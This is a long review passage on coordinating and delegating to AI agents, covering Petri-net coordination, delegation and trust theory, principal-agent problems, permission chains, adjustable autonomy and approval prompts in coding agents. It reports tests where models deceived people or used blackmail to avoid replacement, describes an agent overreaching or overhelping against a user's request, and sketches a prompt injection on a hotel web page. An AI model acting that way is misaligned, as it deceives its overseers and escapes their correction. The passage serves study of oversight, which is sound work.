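One could defend TB-CSPN by saying that the system as a whole persists because its tokens do. The same defence would work for LangGraph, which LangChain describes as built around a shared state that every step can read and update. Either stateless components can be agents when the system around them stores state, or most of TB-CSPN's agents are also "orchestrated functions".

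Borghoff and colleagues offer the memory results as an answer to the state-space explosion, but a running program is in only one state at a time, so its memory use reveals little about how many states a checker would have to search. Their better argument is that the net describes only the workflow and leaves the meaning of each message inside the tokens, so the net for 100 agents can have the same shape as the net for 10. This should make checking easier, although extra tokens can still multiply the states, and the check no longer covers what the messages mean.

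The comparison with LangGraph at this scale is also weak. Delays and memory use reportedly became unacceptable beyond 25 agents, and the figure of more than 200 megabytes of memory for 100 agents is an extrapolation that again assumes three model calls per item.

### The case for keeping coordination out of the model

The better reasons for using a design like TB-CSPN concern control and would hold even if it saved no time. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) applies TB-CSPN to drones and ground robots that watch a stretch of coast. In the example, radar detects a low-flying object and a radio receiver picks up what may be a drone's control signal. Consultants turn these observations into tokens labelled "PossibleUAV" and "LikelyDroneLink". If the two tokens arrive close enough together, a transition combines them into a candidate target.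 A camera image can then upgrade the candidate to a confirmed threat. The system sends an interception mission only if a human operator also supplies an authorisation token.

The paper works through three ways in which no mission results:

- The camera image arrives too late. The earlier evidence has expired, so the system never confirms a threat.
- The supervisor withholds authorisation, perhaps because the rules of engagement forbid an interception. The confirmed threat stays on record in case the supervisor changes their mind.
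- The radio consultant labels the signal as civilian traffic. The labels conflict, so the transition does not fire, and both labels stay visible to the supervisor.

A language model that coordinated the same agents might handle all three cases well, but it might also hide the conflict in a fluent summary or treat an old image as a new one. It could make these mistakes on one run and not on the next. The net sets out the conditions for a mission in advance, where anyone can inspect them. Borghoff and colleagues accept that this makes the system less flexible, and that toolkits built on free conversation between models are useful for prototypes and open-ended tasks. They are surely right that losing some flexibility is worthwhile for decisions such as an interception, when nobody could otherwise explain them afterwards.

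Writing a rule down does not make it correct, however. Each token in the coastal system carries the time of its creation, t, and a period of validity, ttl. Two tokens can combine if their expiry times are close enough:

|(t′ + ttl′) − (t + ttl)| ≤ threshold

Suppose the threshold is ten seconds. A radar reading from second 0 that is valid for 60 seconds and a camera image from second 55 that is valid for 5 seconds both expire at second 60, so they pass. Yet a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers more than a kilometre between the two observations. If both observations had been made at the same instant, the tokens would have failed, because their expiry times would be 55 seconds apart. A guard that compared creation times would avoid this. The formal notation at least makes the problem easy to find, which it would not be if a model were instructed to use "recent" evidence.

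Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, go further and propose building some of the rules into programmable chips. They argue that a system of several agents can fail even when each agent reasons well, because a message arrives late or someone under pressure bypasses an approval. A chip that blocks the action until an approval token arrives would be much harder to bypass than software. The proposal is conceptual, and they have neither built a prototype nor worked out how to change the rules safely when agents join or fail during a mission.

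Both 2026 papers repeat the claim that TB-CSPN's coordination overhead grows more slowly than the number of agents, and apply it to swarms. The scaling test measured memory and throughput in software. Drones also have to exchange messages over radio links that can be slow, jammed or broken, and neither paper measures the overhead this adds.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about what formal coordination can guarantee. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) proposes a programming language for the messages between LLM agents. With it, a developer can prove before running a program that its agents will not deadlock waiting for each other's messages, but not that the models' answers will be correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* adds that messages between language models can drift in meaning over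 several rounds without an obvious error at any step, a failure that older coordination theories did not have to account for.

TB-CSPN limits the drift by passing on labels and scores instead of free text, but a language model still produces the labels. If the model misread the care-home call and gave "people trapped" a score of 0.6, no boat would be sent to Mill Lane, even though the net had worked as designed.

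## Delegating a task to an agent

When the duty officer relied on a language model to read the care-home call, he or she also gave up most of the chance to spot the mistake. Coordination rules like those in the net do not specify which tasks are safe to delegate, or who is responsible for a task that the delegate passes on to someone else.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, developed a theory of these choices in the 1990s and set it out in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They treat a delegated task as an action paired with the result it should bring about. Someone who delegates a result also delegates some action that produces it, even without knowing which action.

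### Relying on someone with or without an agreement

In weak delegation, one agent exploits what another will do anyway. For example, Ana is flying to a wedding in Lisbon and plans to ride into town with her cousin, who always rents a car at the airport, but she hasn't told him. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, define weak delegation by the delegator's mental state. Ana wants the lift, believes that her cousin can and will drive into town, prefers this to the alternatives, and has decided not to arrange a transfer herself. The last condition separates delegation from hope, because if she booked a taxi just in case, she would not be relying on him.

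In mild delegation, Ana prompts the behaviour without asking for it. She might post her arrival time in the family chat and hope that her cousin offers. In strong delegation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call "strict", she asks and he agrees. Both then know that she is relying on him, and he has a commitment to her. Driving off without her would break a promise only if the delegation was strong.

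People rely on software in all three ways. Ana may book a tight connection because she counts on the airline's system to rebook her if she misses it (weak). She may put the wedding in a calendar that her AI assistant scans, expecting it to suggest flights (mild). Or she may tell the assistant to book a flight, and it accepts the task (strong).

Some researchers would not call the weak form delegation. *Delegation as a communicative act* treats delegation as an act of communication with the delegate, which rules out Ana's silent plan. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, accepts that his notion is broader than the one organisations use. When an organisation delegates, it also gives the delegate power, resources and some of its responsibility. The narrower meaning suits contracts better, but the broad one covers a common fault in automated systems,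 where a designer relies on users to read an activity log that none of them agreed to read.

### How much to leave open

In closed delegation, the user fixes the method and leaves only the execution to the agent. For example, Ana might tell her assistant to buy seat 12A on the 9:40 flight on Friday with a particular card. If she instead asks it to get her to Lisbon by Friday night for under €400, she is using open delegation, where the user specifies a result and the agent makes the plan. Most real requests fall between the two.

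An instruction can also leave open whether to act at all. "Rebook me if it looks necessary" requires the assistant to decide what would make rebooking necessary and then check for it, whereas "Rebook me if there is a strike on Friday" only requires it to check for a strike.

People often delegate openly to save effort or because they lack the skill. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that people also do so because they don't know enough about conditions at the time and place of the action. Ana cannot specify on Monday which flight will still have seats on Thursday. If she also leaves the choice of hotel to someone else, the trip may follow a plan that nobody knows in full, although each part is known to at least one agent.

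Separately, Ana can choose to check the booking herself, leave the check to the assistant, give it to a third party, or have nobody do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider a delegate more autonomous when its task is less specified, when it makes more decisions, and when its client does less of the checking. So an assistant that follows exact instructions can still have considerable autonomy if Ana never looks at the confirmation.

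### Help that departs from the request

A capable delegate may see that the request is a poor way to get what the client wants. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify what it can then do. If Ana has asked for the 9:40 flight, the possibilities are:

- Literal help: the assistant books the 9:40.
- Overhelp: it books the 9:40 and also reserves a hotel room.
- Critical help: it gets her to Lisbon by another route, because the 9:40 is often late.
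- Critical overhelp: it changes the route and reserves the room.
- Hyper-critical help: it books no flight, because her calendar shows an operation two days earlier, and arranges for her to watch the wedding by video.

In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Falcone and Castelfranchi add sub-help, which is help that falls short of the request. For example, the assistant finds the flight but does not buy the ticket.

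Extra help can cause conflict even when the helper means well. The new route may leave Ana's sister, who was going to share a taxi from the 9:40, waiting at the airport. Ana may know something that makes the new route worse, such as a closed metro line. The change may also exceed the assistant's role, even if it is an improvement. Falcone and Castelfranchi saw that a more intelligent and autonomous delegate would be less passively obedient, and so more likely to do something its client did not expect. They did not consider this a reason to avoid such delegates, because a client often needs one that knows more than the client does.

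### Trust behind the decision

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust the mental counterpart of delegation. They were arguing against economists who reduced trust to an estimate of the chance of success. In their view the estimate rests on separate beliefs about the delegate and the situation, and these can be combined as follows:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

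Each factor is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how sure the delegator is. Suppose Ana assigns 0.9 to a suitable seat being available, 0.9 to her assistant being able to book it, 1 to the assistant intending to book it, and 0.8 to it carrying on if the first payment fails. Her trust is the product, about 0.65. It would be about the same if she had complete confidence in the assistant but assigned only 0.65 to a seat being available. In the first case, she could choose a better assistant or monitor this one. In the second, no assistant would help much, and she should book earlier.

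Multiplying the beliefs assumes they are independent, which is doubtful for AI agents, since one that is bad at a job may also be quick to declare it finished. But separating the beliefs is useful even if their product is only a rough estimate.

Trust also has to be high enough for the stakes. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for a limit on acceptable damage, so Ana may refuse to rely on an agent if failure would mean missing the wedding, however unlikely that is. People who trust too much delegate too openly and check too little, while those who trust too little over-specify the task, which wastes the delegate's knowledge, and make checks that take more effort than they save. Trust can also change during the work, and *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) links changes in a delegate's freedom to a crisis of trust.

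### Choosing a delegate by tender

Ana needs a way to find a delegate before she can decide whether to trust it. The computer scientist Reid Smith published the best-known procedure, the Contract Net protocol, in 1980. An agent with a task to hand out acts as the manager, and the one that takes it becomes the contractor. If Ana's assistant were the manager, it would go through four steps:

1. Announcement. It broadcasts a description of the task, such as travel from Lyon to Lisbon by Friday night, with the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
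2. Bids. Each agent that receives the announcement decides whether it is suitable and free. Those that are interested reply with what they can offer.
3. Award. The assistant compares the bids and awards the contract to the agent with the best one.
4. Report. The contractor does the work, sends progress reports if necessary, and finally reports the result.

The choice is mutual, because contractors also choose which tasks to bid for. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the award creates a strong delegation, and usually an open one. A contractor can become a manager by announcing part of its task to others, so a single award can lead to a chain of delegations.

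Smith designed the protocol for machines that were solving one problem together, so he could assume that bidders would state their suitability honestly. That assumption fails when the bidders belong to competing companies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, keeps the tender but adds protections for an open market. In its sample bid, the bidder offers to do a job in five minutes for five dollars in digital currency, with a privacy guarantee and a 50-cent bond. The delegator would check the bidder's skill certificates before accepting. The payment would stay in escrow until someone had verified the work, and a contractor that defaulted might have to pay any increase in price when the job was re-tendered.

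These steps take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent should skip them and just do the work when a task is short, predictable and unimportant. The rest of their framework is also a design, with no experiments showing how such a market would behave. A separate proposal, *AESP* (2026), matches its requirements to the components of a payment protocol that keeps a human as the final economic authority.

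### Hidden information and diverging aims

The principal-agent problem, as economists call it, arises when a principal relies on an agent that knows things the principal does not and may want something different. It has two main forms. In adverse selection, the agent hides facts about itself before the principal hires it. A booking agent might claim to search every airline when it searches only those that pay it commission. In moral hazard, the agent hides what it does after it is hired. It might check three fares and report that it compared 40. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

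In their theory of help, Castelfranchi and Falcone deliberately set aside the delegate's own goals and studied conflicts that arise from the delegate's wish to help. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that designers of LLM systems can no longer ignore those goals. A model that supervises others has limited information, because each sub-agent works with its own documents and tools and may reveal little of its reasoning. In theory the supervisor could read everything, but its context window may be too small, and models tend to lose track of details in long texts. For a human supervisor, checking all the work can take longer than doing it. Rauba and colleagues point out that if full monitoring took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

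As examples of diverging aims, they cite tests in which models deceived people or, in simulated companies, used blackmail to avoid being replaced. They interpret such "scheming" in familiar economic terms, as moral hazard when an agent secretly works against its principal now, and as adverse selection when it behaves well until it has gained trust and access.

Their main example of a remedy concerns a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of finding $2,000 of gold, instead of $500, from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to make the effort, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes the effort worthwhile and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. (If the effort of 10 in the example means a cost of $10 to the miner, a $30 bonus would be enough.)

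What would serve as a bonus for a language model is much less clear. Rauba and colleagues reply to a related objection, that models are not rational economic actors, by noting that developers train them to optimise objectives. But a model trained on one objective will not necessarily respond to a payment offered during a job, and the paper does not test any incentive scheme. The second remedy from economic theory is to restrict the possible outcomes. Ana can give her assistant a card that works only for refundable fares, even if she knows nothing about the assistant's motives. This seems more practical for now, and it also protects her against honest mistakes.

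### Setting limits before the work starts

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want developers to write such restrictions down as requirements, instead of scattering them through prompts and tool settings. The boundary in their title covers what a system may do, with how much oversight, and how control returns to people. They divide the system's possible actions into three tiers, which for Ana's assistant might look like this:

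- Autonomous: it may compare fares and read her calendar without asking.
- Advisory: it may prepare a booking, but needs her approval to pay.
- Prohibited: it may never cancel a ticket she already holds, whatever anyone tells it.

Arora and colleagues' main example is a group of agents that prepares hospital patients to go home. The agents may read charts and compare medication lists on their own. They draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but may not sign the discharge order or send anything to the patient. Control returns to staff under conditions set in advance, for example if information is still missing from a chart after two hours, or if two agents cannot resolve a disagreement within a fixed number of attempts. The people who write the requirements therefore decide how long the agents keep trying, and Arora and colleagues blame much runaway behaviour on requirements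 that leave this out.

A team would also have to justify using an agent at all. The task should have steps that nobody can predict and require actions across several systems, and the agent should offer a measurable advantage over a simpler tool. The hospital team, for instance, might commit to cutting delays by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes. A proposed code-review agent fails four of the six criteria, so its developers should use an ordinary prompted model. Booking Ana's return flight might well fail too, since a booking website already handles it.

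One of their rules excludes agents where actions are irreversible or high-stakes. This seems to conflict with the hospital example, since sending a patient home on the wrong medicine is certainly high-stakes. The rule makes sense only if it applies to what the agent can do without a person's approval. Two experienced practitioners helped shape the scheme, but Arora and colleagues have not yet tested it on a working system.

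Zhu and Cai use "justified delegation" to mean that an agent's permissions should grow only with the evidence. To expand those permissions, a developer would have to show that the agent's actions are traceable, its authority is limited, its failures are detectable, it can recover safely, and people can control it to an appropriate degree. They offer these criteria as a guide to judgement, without a certified score. Ana's assistant might earn permission to buy refundable tickets after several good proposals, but those proposals would be little evidence that it could recover from a double booking.

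Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If the result is too vague to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the agent must divide the task into smaller parts until it can check each one. This works for tickets, dates and prices, but not for a request such as "plan a weekend my parents will enjoy", because every booking can be correct and the parents can still have a miserable weekend. For such tasks, they rely instead on human preferences, feedback and ways to settle disputes.

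### Which of the old distinctions survive

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish closed from open delegation in almost the same way as earlier work, but call them "atomic execution" and "open-ended delegation". The question of who checks the result also remains, and now includes whether the checker sees only the outcome or the whole process.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish trust, a delegator's private judgement about a particular task, from reputation, an agent's public record. Strangers can use the record more easily, but an agent can improve it by accepting only easy jobs. Castelfranchi and Falcone's separate beliefs help a delegator interpret such a record, because a long list of simple bookings is evidence of persistence but not much evidence of the ability to handle a strike.

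Weak and mild delegation have largely dropped out of use. Tomašev and colleagues include a transfer of authority and responsibility in their definition of delegation, which is Castelfranchi's organisational sense. The levels of help have no close equivalent either. Permissions can stop some overhelp, since an assistant that cannot pay hotels cannot book one unasked, but they do not distinguish an assistant that buys the 9:40 ticket from one that buys a different ticket at the same price. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are allowed but ambiguous rather than pass them along without thought. The older terms would let a client state more exactly how far that questioning may go, such as "suggest critical help, but give me only literal help until I agree".

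### Keeping authority from growing down a chain

Suppose Ana's assistant delegates a task to a travel agent program, which delegates part of it to a hotel-booking program. Each may have its own tools and permissions. Unless a rule prevents it, the assistant could use the others to do something Ana had forbidden it to do.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authority must never grow at any step. When one agent calls another, the stricter security settings apply. The second agent may use only the tools that both sets of permissions allow, its budget and memory access cannot grow, and any requirement for human approval carries over. For example, if the assistant may search for hotels and pay up to €300, and the hotel program may search, pay up to €1,000 and email guests, then for this job the hotel program may search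 and pay up to €300 but may not send email.

In the evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that broke a policy, and agents still completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. It eliminated the observed cases of security settings loosening down a chain. About one violation in 20 still got past it, which may be tolerable for a hotel search but not for transferring company funds.

Tomašev and colleagues call the same principle privilege attenuation. They suggest digital tokens that each agent can restrict before passing them on, for example to read-only access to a single folder. They also want a sudden drop in an agent's reputation to cancel its permissions all along the chain.

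Neither approach prevents an agent from misusing authority it has. A prompt injection on a hotel's web page could make the agent choose the worst room at €299, and the payment would pass every authorization check. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

### Who answers when a delegate delegates again

Under the rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a delegate is responsible to whoever contracted it for the whole task, including any part it subcontracts. Ana's assistant has no contract with the hotel program, so if the program books the wrong week, the assistant holds the travel agent responsible, and the travel agent seeks compensation from the hotel program.

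Checking follows the same path. The travel agent verifies the hotel booking and passes a signed statement up to the assistant. The assistant then checks the travel agent's own work and whether the travel agent checked the hotel program's work. The signature proves who approved the booking, but the dates may still be wrong, because a travel agent that misread Ana's dates will sign for the wrong week without detecting the mistake.

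In a long delegation chain, a person cannot reasonably audit every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. If agents ask too often, the person may start approving requests without checking them, which defeats the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control serves mainly to take the blame.

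Liability also requires someone who can pay. A program can lose a bond, but a 50-cent bond will not compensate Ana for a missed wedding. In practice, the company that operates the travel agent has to be liable, and signed statements are useful mainly because they help identify that company. Ana remains answerable for what she chose to delegate and the limits she set. Her relatives may have lost their rooms through the same mistake even though they delegated nothing, and Zhu and Cai argue that affected people like them need their own means of complaint and redress.

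The neglected idea of weak delegation also matters here. Suppose the travel agent never hired the hotel program and instead relied on a public website's list of available rooms. Nobody had agreed to keep that list accurate for the agent, so there may be nobody further down the chain to claim against. In that case, responsibility stops with the travel agent, which chose to rely on the list.

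## Passing control between agents and people

Ana can set her assistant's limits before it starts work, but the best division of labour may change as the work proceeds. If a strike closes Lisbon airport while the assistant is booking, she may want to choose a new route herself and then hand the job back. Engineers studied such handovers long before LLM agents existed, and began by trying to describe how much of a job a machine was doing.

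### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, set out a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. At level 1, the person makes all the decisions. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person time to stop the action, and at level 7 it acts first and always reports afterwards. At level 10, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. A coding agent that asks for approval is at level 5. One that keeps a log people can open if they want to is closer to level 8, where the computer reports only when asked.

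Many systems have no single level of automation. In the flood control room, software collects and interprets the calls, the duty officer decides, and software sends out the directive. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore sets separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The control room would score low for choosing an action and high for the other three. To choose the levels, a designer first considers the effects on people, such as their workload, awareness of the situation and possible loss of skills, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes.

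An experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* supports treating the functions separately. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, people who had left the actions to it recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload and improved their situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

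### The case against a single scale

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that "autonomy" mixes two qualities. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. The opposite error is to give a machine freedom in situations it cannot handle.

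A machine can be high on one quality and low on the other, so the levels do not form a reliable order. A mission also involves many functions at once, each with its own division of work. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Department of Defense to abandon its debate over how to define the levels.

Most of this criticism applies to giving a whole system one number, and using four separate levels already addresses part of it. The objection about interdependence is harder to answer because software that takes over part of a job changes the part that remains. Once a language model filters the flood calls, the duty officer has to judge what it may have missed, a new task that appears on none of the four scales.

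*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) proposes an alternative called "coactive design", which starts from how the partners depend on each other. A designer might ask what the officer needs from the program that plans ambulance routes. The officer should be able to see which bridges the program treats as open, know when it is about to change a route, and correct it.

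Johnson and colleagues include adjustable autonomy, in which an agent's freedom to decide can change while it is working, among the approaches that rely on levels. This grouping is reasonable, since much of that research treats control as something that one party holds at a time. But even a route planner that is easy to observe and correct needs a rule for what to do if the officer does not answer.

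### The Electric Elves

The best-known model of rules for passing control was developed after an office system went wrong. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, a team of software agents that served a research group at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which tracked the researcher's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered the researcher for talks and ordered lunch. Friday asked questions through a dialog box on the researcher's workstation or through a handheld device.

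Friday's hardest regular decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better, but could take a while to reply, and the other attendees might already be in the meeting room.

The first version learned from examples. Friday asked users what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules: one to choose an action and one to choose who should decide. When the rules gave a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely while the user's colleagues wasted their time. The developers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. Once the system was running day and night, it made some dramatic errors:

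- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a rule correctly but ignoring the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk that he did not want to give, after another bad generalisation and another expired time limit.

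Better training data might eventually have fixed the rules, but Scerri and colleagues thought it would take a very large amount. They blamed the design, which made a single, rigid transfer of control and did not account for how a delay or mistake would affect the rest of the team.

### A plan for several handovers

They instead propose transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of handovers that the agent plans in advance. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has control for up to five minutes, after which the agent decides. A strategy can also include D, an action that changes the arrangements with other people to allow more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting. In HDA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no reply comes, and eventually decides for itself.

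To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each one, meaning its average value over everything that might happen. If the agent asks and then acts after T minutes without a reply, the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Qₕ − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qₐ − W(T)]

Qₕ and Qₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions. W(t) is the loss from delaying the decision until time t, p(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, and S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T. The integral covers the cases in which the person replies by time T, and the last term covers those in which they don't. In the full model, the quality of a decision can also change with time.

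Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and Friday's own is worth 6. Waiting t minutes reduces the payoff by 0.02t², so each minute reduces it by more than the one before. The human's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long Friday has already waited.

If Friday acts at once, the result is worth 6. If it waits indefinitely, it always gets the better decision, but waiting reduces its value by 4 on average, so the result is again worth 6. If it asks and then acts after ten minutes without a reply, the result is worth 7.47 on average. The cases in which the user answers contribute 6.00 of this. The other 1.47 comes from the 37 per cent chance of no answer, when Friday's decision is by then worth 6 − 2 = 4.

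Ten minutes is also the best limit. Each extra minute of waiting brings roughly a 10 per cent chance of a decision that is better by 4, an expected gain of about 0.4. After t minutes, each further minute loses 0.04t, so the gain and the loss are equal at ten minutes.

In the Electric Elves, users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations and about an hour on a handheld device. With all the other numbers unchanged, the strategies compare as follows:

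| Average time to reply | Wait indefinitely | Act after 5 minutes | Act after the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 (20 minutes) |
| 10 minutes | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 (10 minutes) |
| 60 minutes | −134 | 5.8 | 6.1 (under 2 minutes) |

The faster someone usually replies, the longer it pays to wait for them. A user with a handheld device is so unlikely to answer in time that Friday should more or less decide alone. (The −134 assumes that the cost keeps growing for ever. The model allows for a deadline after which it stops, for instance when everyone gives up and leaves.)

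A time limit is not always useful. If the penalty for waiting were a constant 0.3 a minute, waiting another minute would always be worthwhile, and Friday should never take the decision back. At a constant 0.5 a minute, it should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that taking control back is worthwhile only if something changes during the wait, such as the penalty growing faster or a reply becoming less likely.

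The model also explains the 50 postponements. Suppose that Friday has waited ten minutes in vain and can postpone the meeting by ten minutes, which resets the penalty for waiting. Postponing returns it to its original problem, worth 7.47, instead of leaving it with a decision worth 6. It is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for delaying the other people is less than 1.47. But the comparison is the same every ten minutes, so Friday would keep postponing. To prevent this, the penalty has to grow with each postponement, since the people waiting would certainly mind each one more.

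The final version of Friday used a Markov decision process, which is like the POMDPs in the centaur model but without hidden states. It made many thousands of decisions about autonomy over several months. Scerri and colleagues, who built and used the system themselves, report that these decisions were consistently sensible. Users also wanted some firm guarantees, so the developers let them forbid or require particular actions, whatever the result of the calculation.

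The weakness of any such calculation is that someone has to estimate how much each decision is worth, say 10 for one and 6 for another, and the result can depend heavily on the difference. A five-minute limit works well when Friday's judgement is nearly as good as its user's, but badly when the user's is ten times better.

### When either side can start the change

The Friday agent calculates when control should move. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's adjustable social autonomy, either the person or the agent can start the change. Ana might restrict her assistant after it pays for the same ticket twice, or the assistant might ask her to choose a route because the strike has made its usual methods unreliable.

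Ana can give the assistant more or less freedom in several ways. She can change how closely she specifies the work, how closely she checks it, and whether the assistant may reopen the terms of the job. The transfer-of-control model cannot represent these changes because no decision passes from one party to the other.

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, a client reacts to a crisis of trust, while a delegate adjusts its own freedom when it has more or less confidence in itself or the circumstances than its client does. *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) applies this idea to robots.

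An agent that widens its own freedom is more dangerous than one that narrows it. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the multi-agent research community, that gaining autonomy should not replace respect for the limits a user has chosen. A reasonable rule would let Ana's assistant give up authority on its own but require her approval before it takes more. Even giving up authority can do harm, though, if Ana is on a plane and cannot answer.

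### Approval prompts and escalation rules

Most current LLM agents hand over control at points that a developer or user set in advance. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns. The agent may pause for approval before each consequential action. It may act and then show the result for review. Or it may work alone until it meets a warning sign, such as an irreversible step or low confidence, and then escalate the decision to someone with more authority.

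Coding agents show how fast these designs are changing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) says that Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file write and command, so users could not leave a long task running unattended. By August, Anthropic had changed the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier now checks each action and blocks any that looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

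Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can have it ask for approval before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a closed-off area with limited access to files and the internet), or never. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a further option that sends eligible requests to a second agent, so an approval in the record may have come from an AI rather than a person.

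*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical escalation rule as a formula. The agent should ask a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. The list and the limit are easy to enforce, but the threshold is harder because someone has to choose it and the agent has to estimate its own chance of success.

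DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Asking costs the person some labour, cₗ, and a wrong action costs more, c_w. An agent that is right with probability p should ask when (1 − p) × c_w is greater than cₗ, which is the same as

p < 1 − cₗ / c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure.

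One study tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting which hotel guests would cancel. Each prompt included a hint and stated how accurate it was. When the prompt gave no costs, GPT-5 mini was as likely to act as to ask when the hint was about 53 per cent accurate. For two other models, the estimated figure was above 100 per cent, so they would usually ask even if they were certain to be right. Neither habit is wrong in itself, but a model's size and family did not predict which one it had, so a developer would have to test for it.

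GPT-5 mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 87 per cent when it was told that a mistake carried four times the penalty of a question and was given more time to reason. With further training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached almost 100 per cent, but the prompt still stated how accurate the hint was. The trained model had learned to do the arithmetic but not to judge its own reliability, so when the prompt left out that figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

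The two-cost rule also assumes that the person's answer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior LLM agent that can pass its task to a senior one. If n steps remain, the junior should escalate when its chance of success is below

q − γ/L + nκ/L

Here q is the chance that the senior succeeds, γ is the cost of the handover, L is the cost of failure, and κ is the cost of each further step by the junior. With q = 0.95, γ = 2 and L = 20, the threshold at the end of the job is 0.85. With ten steps left and κ = 0.1, it is 0.90, because handing over also saves the cost of the junior's remaining steps.

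### What the person sees

Asking a person for approval gives them little control if they cannot judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, points out that prompts usually show a command instead of its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is inside the script. Getting many of these prompts leads some users to approve everything automatically.

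Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such requests. They recommend that tools show whether an action can be undone and not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may just be tired. They also recommend letting users reject an approach as well as a single action. At present, someone who refuses a command to delete a folder may have to refuse three other commands that would do the same thing.

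In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either asking the user about each action or having a model review it. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

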